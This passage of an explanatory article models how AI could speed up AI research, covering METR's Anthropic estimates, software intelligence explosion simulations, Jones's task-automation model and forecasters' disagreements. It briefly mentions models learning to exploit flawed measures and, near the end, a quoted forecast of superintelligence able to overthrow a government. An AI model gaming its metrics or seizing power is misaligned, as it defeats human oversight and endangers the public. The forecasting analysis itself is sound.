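AI's share of the combined effect also depends on other assumptions. If labour and compute are complements, a company has to expand compute even when it is expensive, and AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling. AI's share would be larger if Anthropic was slow to move compute into experiments, but it would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli considers that very unlikely because AI companies constantly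 review how they use their compute.

Anthropic's spending is a partial check and suggests that the adjustment was incomplete. Model development took about 60% of the company's compute spending in 2025. If total compute had stayed on its old trend, devoting all of it to development would have raised development compute to only about 1.7 times its usual level, well short of a 2.5-fold or threefold expansion. Total spending does not seem to have risen above its old trend, at least until it jumped in the third quarter of 2026.

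Even if Anthropic had expanded experiment compute to 1.7 times its old trend, researchers would still need to be about 3.5 times as fast for software to improve 2.5 times as fast, and almost 5 times as fast for it to improve 3 times as fast. These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find. Both are well below Cotra's figure of 10 but above Kwa's estimate for the spring.

The two sides also mean different things by AI's share. On Tadepalli's account, Anthropic expanded its experiments because AI had made its researchers faster. Without AI, it would have had no reason to expand them, and nearly all of the joint effect would have disappeared. In that sense, METR's 80% can be right even if much of the gain came through additional chips. If Anthropic had kept the AI tools but been unable to expand its experiments, only part of the effect would have disappeared. This second comparison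 matters for regulation, and Tadepalli concludes that it favours limits on research compute.

### Could hiring have had the same effect?

Human hiring seems to explain little of the acceleration, though one Anthropic researcher considered it the biggest factor. The company was already growing quickly before October 2025, so only hiring above the old trend could have sped up progress. Suppose Anthropic tripled its research staff over the year instead of doubling it, giving it 1.5 times as many researchers as expected. With equal weights for labour and compute and a λ of 0.7, software would improve about 15% faster and capabilities about 8% faster. That is less than a tenth of the acceleration METR estimates.

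Hiring could have contributed more if the new hires were exceptional or brought better methods from other companies. METR examined Anthropic's headcount but could not publish all of its evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much these factors mattered.

Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up through hiring, no matter how many people it hired. With λ = 0.7, making every researcher three times as fast is equivalent to having 4.8 times as many researchers, and making them ten times as fast is equivalent to having 27 times as many. If Anthropic had 1,000 researchers and research engineers, it would have needed another 3,800 for the threefold speed-up or 26,000 for the tenfold one, on top of its usual hiring. Hiring 3,800 might be possible over several years, but probably not in one, and hiring 26,000 would require a sizable part of the world's AI researchers.

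So far, AI has mostly multiplied researchers' output instead of replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers had seen early signs that this might change. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. While this is true, a company that expands its research staff by 10% gets about 10% more research labour, whether its tools make each person twice or ten times as fast, provided the new hires are as skilled and use the tools as well.

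## What would change if AI did the research itself?

AI tools have multiplied what human researchers get done, but the number of researchers still depends on hiring people, who take decades to grow up and train. If AI systems did all of the research, the number of researchers would depend on software instead. Each AI researcher would be a program running on chips, so making the software twice as efficient would let the same chips run twice as many.

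*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the combined cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. Some of that growth comes from new chips, but better software could keep enlarging the AI workforce even if a company bought no more chips. If progress then sped up by itself, researchers would call it a software intelligence explosion.

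### When better software means more researchers

Forethought illustrates the feedback with a company that has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles, and the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half, so progress speeds up even though the doubling took more work. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows. Progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

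The idea production function gives the same condition. Let the number of AI researchers be proportional to software efficiency, so that L = cA for some constant c, and leave out compute for now. The growth rate of software efficiency is then

g_A = θ (cA)^λ A^(φ−1) = θ c^λ A^(λ+φ−1)

When AI does the research, better software makes the next percentage gain harder to find, but it also adds researchers. If λ is greater than 1 − φ, which is the same as r > 1, the added researchers outweigh the added difficulty and progress speeds up, while below that threshold it slows down. The threshold hardly matters while people do the research.

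A fixed supply of experiment compute makes acceleration harder. Let α be labour's weight in research effort, so that E = K^(1−α) L^α. If K stays the same, the exponent on A falls to αλ + φ − 1, and progress accelerates only if

αr > 1

If labour and compute have equal weights, r has to be above 2. Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ−αλ) times as long as the one before.

The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. Both use λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.6, which give r = 1.5, and in both the first doubling takes 30 days. They differ only in labour's weight.

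| Doubling | Days it takes, α = 1 | Total days, α = 1 | Days it takes, α = 0.5 | Total days, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 26 | 56 | 32 | 62 |
| 3rd | 23 | 79 | 34 | 97 |
| 5th | 17 | 116 | 40 | 173 |
| 10th | 9 | 174 | 56 | 418 |
| 20th | 2 | 217 | 112 | 1,254 |

With α = 1, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. The equation predicts infinitely efficient software after 232 days, which is impossible, so λ or φ would have to change before then. With α = 0.5, αr is only 0.75 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, but software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient in 14 months.

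In practice, the company would probably keep buying chips. Twice as many chips could run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so research effort would double. If the stock of chips grows at a constant rate g_K and αr is below 1, software eventually improves at the rate

g_A = r g_K / (1 − αr)

With r = 1.5, α = 0.5 and 20% more chips each year, AI researchers would eventually triple software efficiency every year. If people did the research instead and their number grew by 20% a year, efficiency would rise by only 31% a year. So AI researchers could greatly raise the pace of progress even if the feedback were too weak to cause an explosion.

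Hiring more people would hardly matter. If a company's AI systems did the work of 900,000 researchers, hiring another 100 people would add about 0.01% to its research labour. The company would have to buy chips to expand its research workforce.

### How fast could progress become?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated a company that has just automated all of its AI research and has a fixed stock of chips. They assume that it can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The results depend mainly on three parameters, which they drew at random from wide ranges:

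| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software speed-up when AI takes over | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to AI research labour (αr) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden call the second parameter r, but their version already includes labour's weight, so it corresponds to αr here.

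Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, making researchers think 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by another 30^0.3, or 2.8, for a total speed-up of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

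The third parameter matters because software can't improve forever. No program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a human expert. In the simulations, αr falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Progress accelerates for only the first sixth of the possible doublings if αr starts at 1.2, but for almost three quarters of them if it starts at 3.6.

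Nobody knows how far away the limits are. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They think software could then go far beyond the brain, because AI can learn from much more and much better data and isn't bound by the brain's physical constraints. They estimate that the total improvement still possible is between a million-fold and ten quadrillion-fold. They acknowledge that this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and that such an improvement would be far larger than any documented gain in training efficiency.

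The results are in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. Three years of progress is roughly the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of recent progress, so software alone has to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year. The last column of the table uses the same range of initial speed-ups but assumes that software then improves at a constant pace, with no feedback.

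| At least this much progress | Share of simulations | Share with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years' worth within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years' worth within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years' worth within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback hardly changes the odds that AI would compress three years of progress into one, probably because the simulations in which progress accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows down. The finding that this compression is likely therefore depends mostly on the assumed initial speed-up. The feedback matters much more for short bursts of very rapid progress, which would leave companies and governments the least time to react.

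Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, since faster progress requires training new models more quickly. The results barely changed. But all their simulations assume that labour can replace compute as easily as in a Cobb-Douglas function, and that any number of AI researchers can work together, which Trammell doubts.

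The median of 1.2 for αr is also a judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They raise it to 4, mainly because better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, and then lower it in several steps. One of these steps, from 4 to 3, accounts for the fixed supply of experiment compute. But if labour and compute have equal weights, and experiment compute used to grow as fast as staff, this step should halve the estimate. The final median would then be about 0.8, and progress in the median case would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller correction by arguing that companies were never able to run many more experiments near the size of their largest models, because those models grew too.

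Inventions that save more compute in larger training runs may also have inflated the estimates of r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this bias is probably small. Companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves training compute little time to grow between measurements. Even in Davidson's hypothetical example, where the second model comes a year after the first and uses three times as much training compute, holding compute fixed only lowers the measured gain from about 3-fold to 2.5-fold. But the same proportional correction would lower an αr of 1.2 to 1.0, so even a modest bias matters when αr is this close to the threshold.

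### What if people still do some of the work?

AI will probably take over research gradually, and the tasks it can't do could hold back the rest. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of complementary tasks, with a fixed budget that a laboratory divides between people and machines in the best way. If machines became infinitely productive at every task they perform, research would at first speed up by a factor of

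[h(1−s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

The share of the budget that went to machines beforehand is s, and h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people would still do. σ is again an elasticity of substitution, but between research tasks instead of between labour and compute. Jones sets s to one third, based on American and international data on research spending, and mostly uses a σ of 0.5, which matches an earlier estimate for the median field of science and technology.

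| Human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.5 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 3,375 times |

In the first row, research only about doubles in speed even though machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. With σ = 0.5, research can't become ten times as fast until AI does about half of the tasks that humans do now. A tenfold speed-up would require machines to be about 100 times as productive as they are now if AI did 60% of those tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it did 80%.

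Jones gives an example from economics. In a minute, a computer can do a calculation for a large statistical analysis that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Other parts of the work, such as finding a good question and suitable data, still take time.

AI research may be better suited to automation than most fields. Jones expects that very capable AI could speed up software design enormously, because nearly all the work is cognitive. But AI research also needs experiments, and a cleverer AI researcher doesn't speed up the chips they run on. If AI takes over no human tasks and improves only half the machine tasks, the maximum speed-up falls from 2.25 to 1.44. Experiments could remain a bottleneck even after AI had replaced every human researcher.

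The formula also takes AI's abilities as given, so it leaves out the feedback loop. It describes the initial jump in speed. With φ below 1, that jump would fade if AI stopped improving.

### Cheaper AI researchers or more capable ones?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines partial automation with the feedback loop. In the usual model, a large enough group of first-year computer science students can outperform the field's best researcher at AI research. The paper treats this as implausible and separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

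An explosion requires AI both to become cheaper and to take over new tasks. If AI becomes cheaper but takes over no new tasks, progress eventually depends on the people doing the remaining tasks. If AI takes over new tasks but doesn't become cheaper, the company's AI workforce doesn't grow and has to be spread across more tasks.

Suppose efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, while the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). With a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

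λη / (1−φ) > 1

λμ / [(1−σ)(1−φ)] > 1

If η is 1, the first condition is the usual one, r > 1. The second is easier to meet when σ is higher, because the remaining human tasks are then less of a bottleneck. The two conditions also imply that an explosion can happen even if people always have some tasks left, as long as their share of tasks keeps shrinking fast enough.

The paper's central estimate of the first ratio is 1.07. Its estimate of the second uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. It also assumes that the lengths of real research tasks follow the same pattern as those in METR's tests. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people, which gives a second ratio of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

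Both conditions hold in 49% of the paper's simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%. The 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations reflect the range of published estimates and the model's own assumptions. The outcome depends above all on how fast AI is becoming more efficient to run. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

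The capability estimate is probably the less reliable one. METR's tests are mostly well-defined tasks, while long research projects also require people to decide what is worth doing. And an AI system that completes a task half the time hasn't fully automated it, because someone still has to find and fix the failures.

The model also leaves out experiment compute. If labour and compute had equal weights and both had grown at the same rate, the two ratios would fall by half, to about 0.5 for efficiency and 1.7 for capability, and only capability would still improve fast enough. But the model may underestimate the effect of AI that chooses research directions better than any person, because this enters the model only as greater efficiency.

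### What do the forecasters disagree about?

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the study of chess programs, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thinks that AI is more likely than not to surpass every human expert before 2029, and that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

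Erdil says the main disagreement is over whether AI systems with fixed compute and data could keep the feedback going through many orders of magnitude of improvement. This depends on how far αr is above 1 and how quickly it falls. In Davidson and Houlden's range, αr has a 58% chance of starting above 1, but only a 27% chance of starting at 2 or more, the level needed for progress to accelerate for at least half of the possible doublings. Someone could therefore accept their range and still think a long explosion is unlikely, even before allowing for the chance that automation takes more than three years.

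Patel expects faster progress than Erdil. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) adds that automated research would produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so if the stock of chips stayed the same, software would have to improve about 12 times as fast as before. This is above Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up of 8, so Patel's forecast requires either a larger initial speed-up or an αr above 1.

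Patel mainly argues that AI will soon be able to do nearly all research tasks, which would bring h close to zero. In 2024, models struggled with high school mathematics contests, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics. AI still shows little sign of asking deep new mathematical questions, but Patel argues that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work and don't need new theories. An AI system that tries many combinations of known ideas could make a lot of progress.

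Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work in AI research is deciding what to measure, since models learn to exploit flawed measures. Patel replies that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. This reply is strong for the main training run, where prediction error has guided progress for years, but weaker for other research tasks, such as designing new evaluations, which AI models did badly in METR's tests.

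The comparison with mathematics also provides little evidence about α. A computer can check a proof with very little compute, but researchers have to train a model to test a new training method. AI could become as good at AI research as it is at mathematics and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to take over engineering but not to produce general superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that AI will surpass people at programming large clusters of chips within a few years. He expects experiments to become much easier and good ideas to become more valuable than good execution, but he does not expect the nature of models to change dramatically. In Jones's model, h would then stay well above zero. But if people kept only a tenth of their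 tasks, the maximum speed-up with σ = 0.5 would still be 225-fold. Progress would stay moderate only if people kept a much larger share of the work or if experiments held progress back.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, has an even shorter forecast. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of it: unless companies slow down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. For automated research to produce it that soon, AI would probably have to take over nearly all of the work within months and bring a large speed-up immediately, because a gradual acceleration would have little time to build up.
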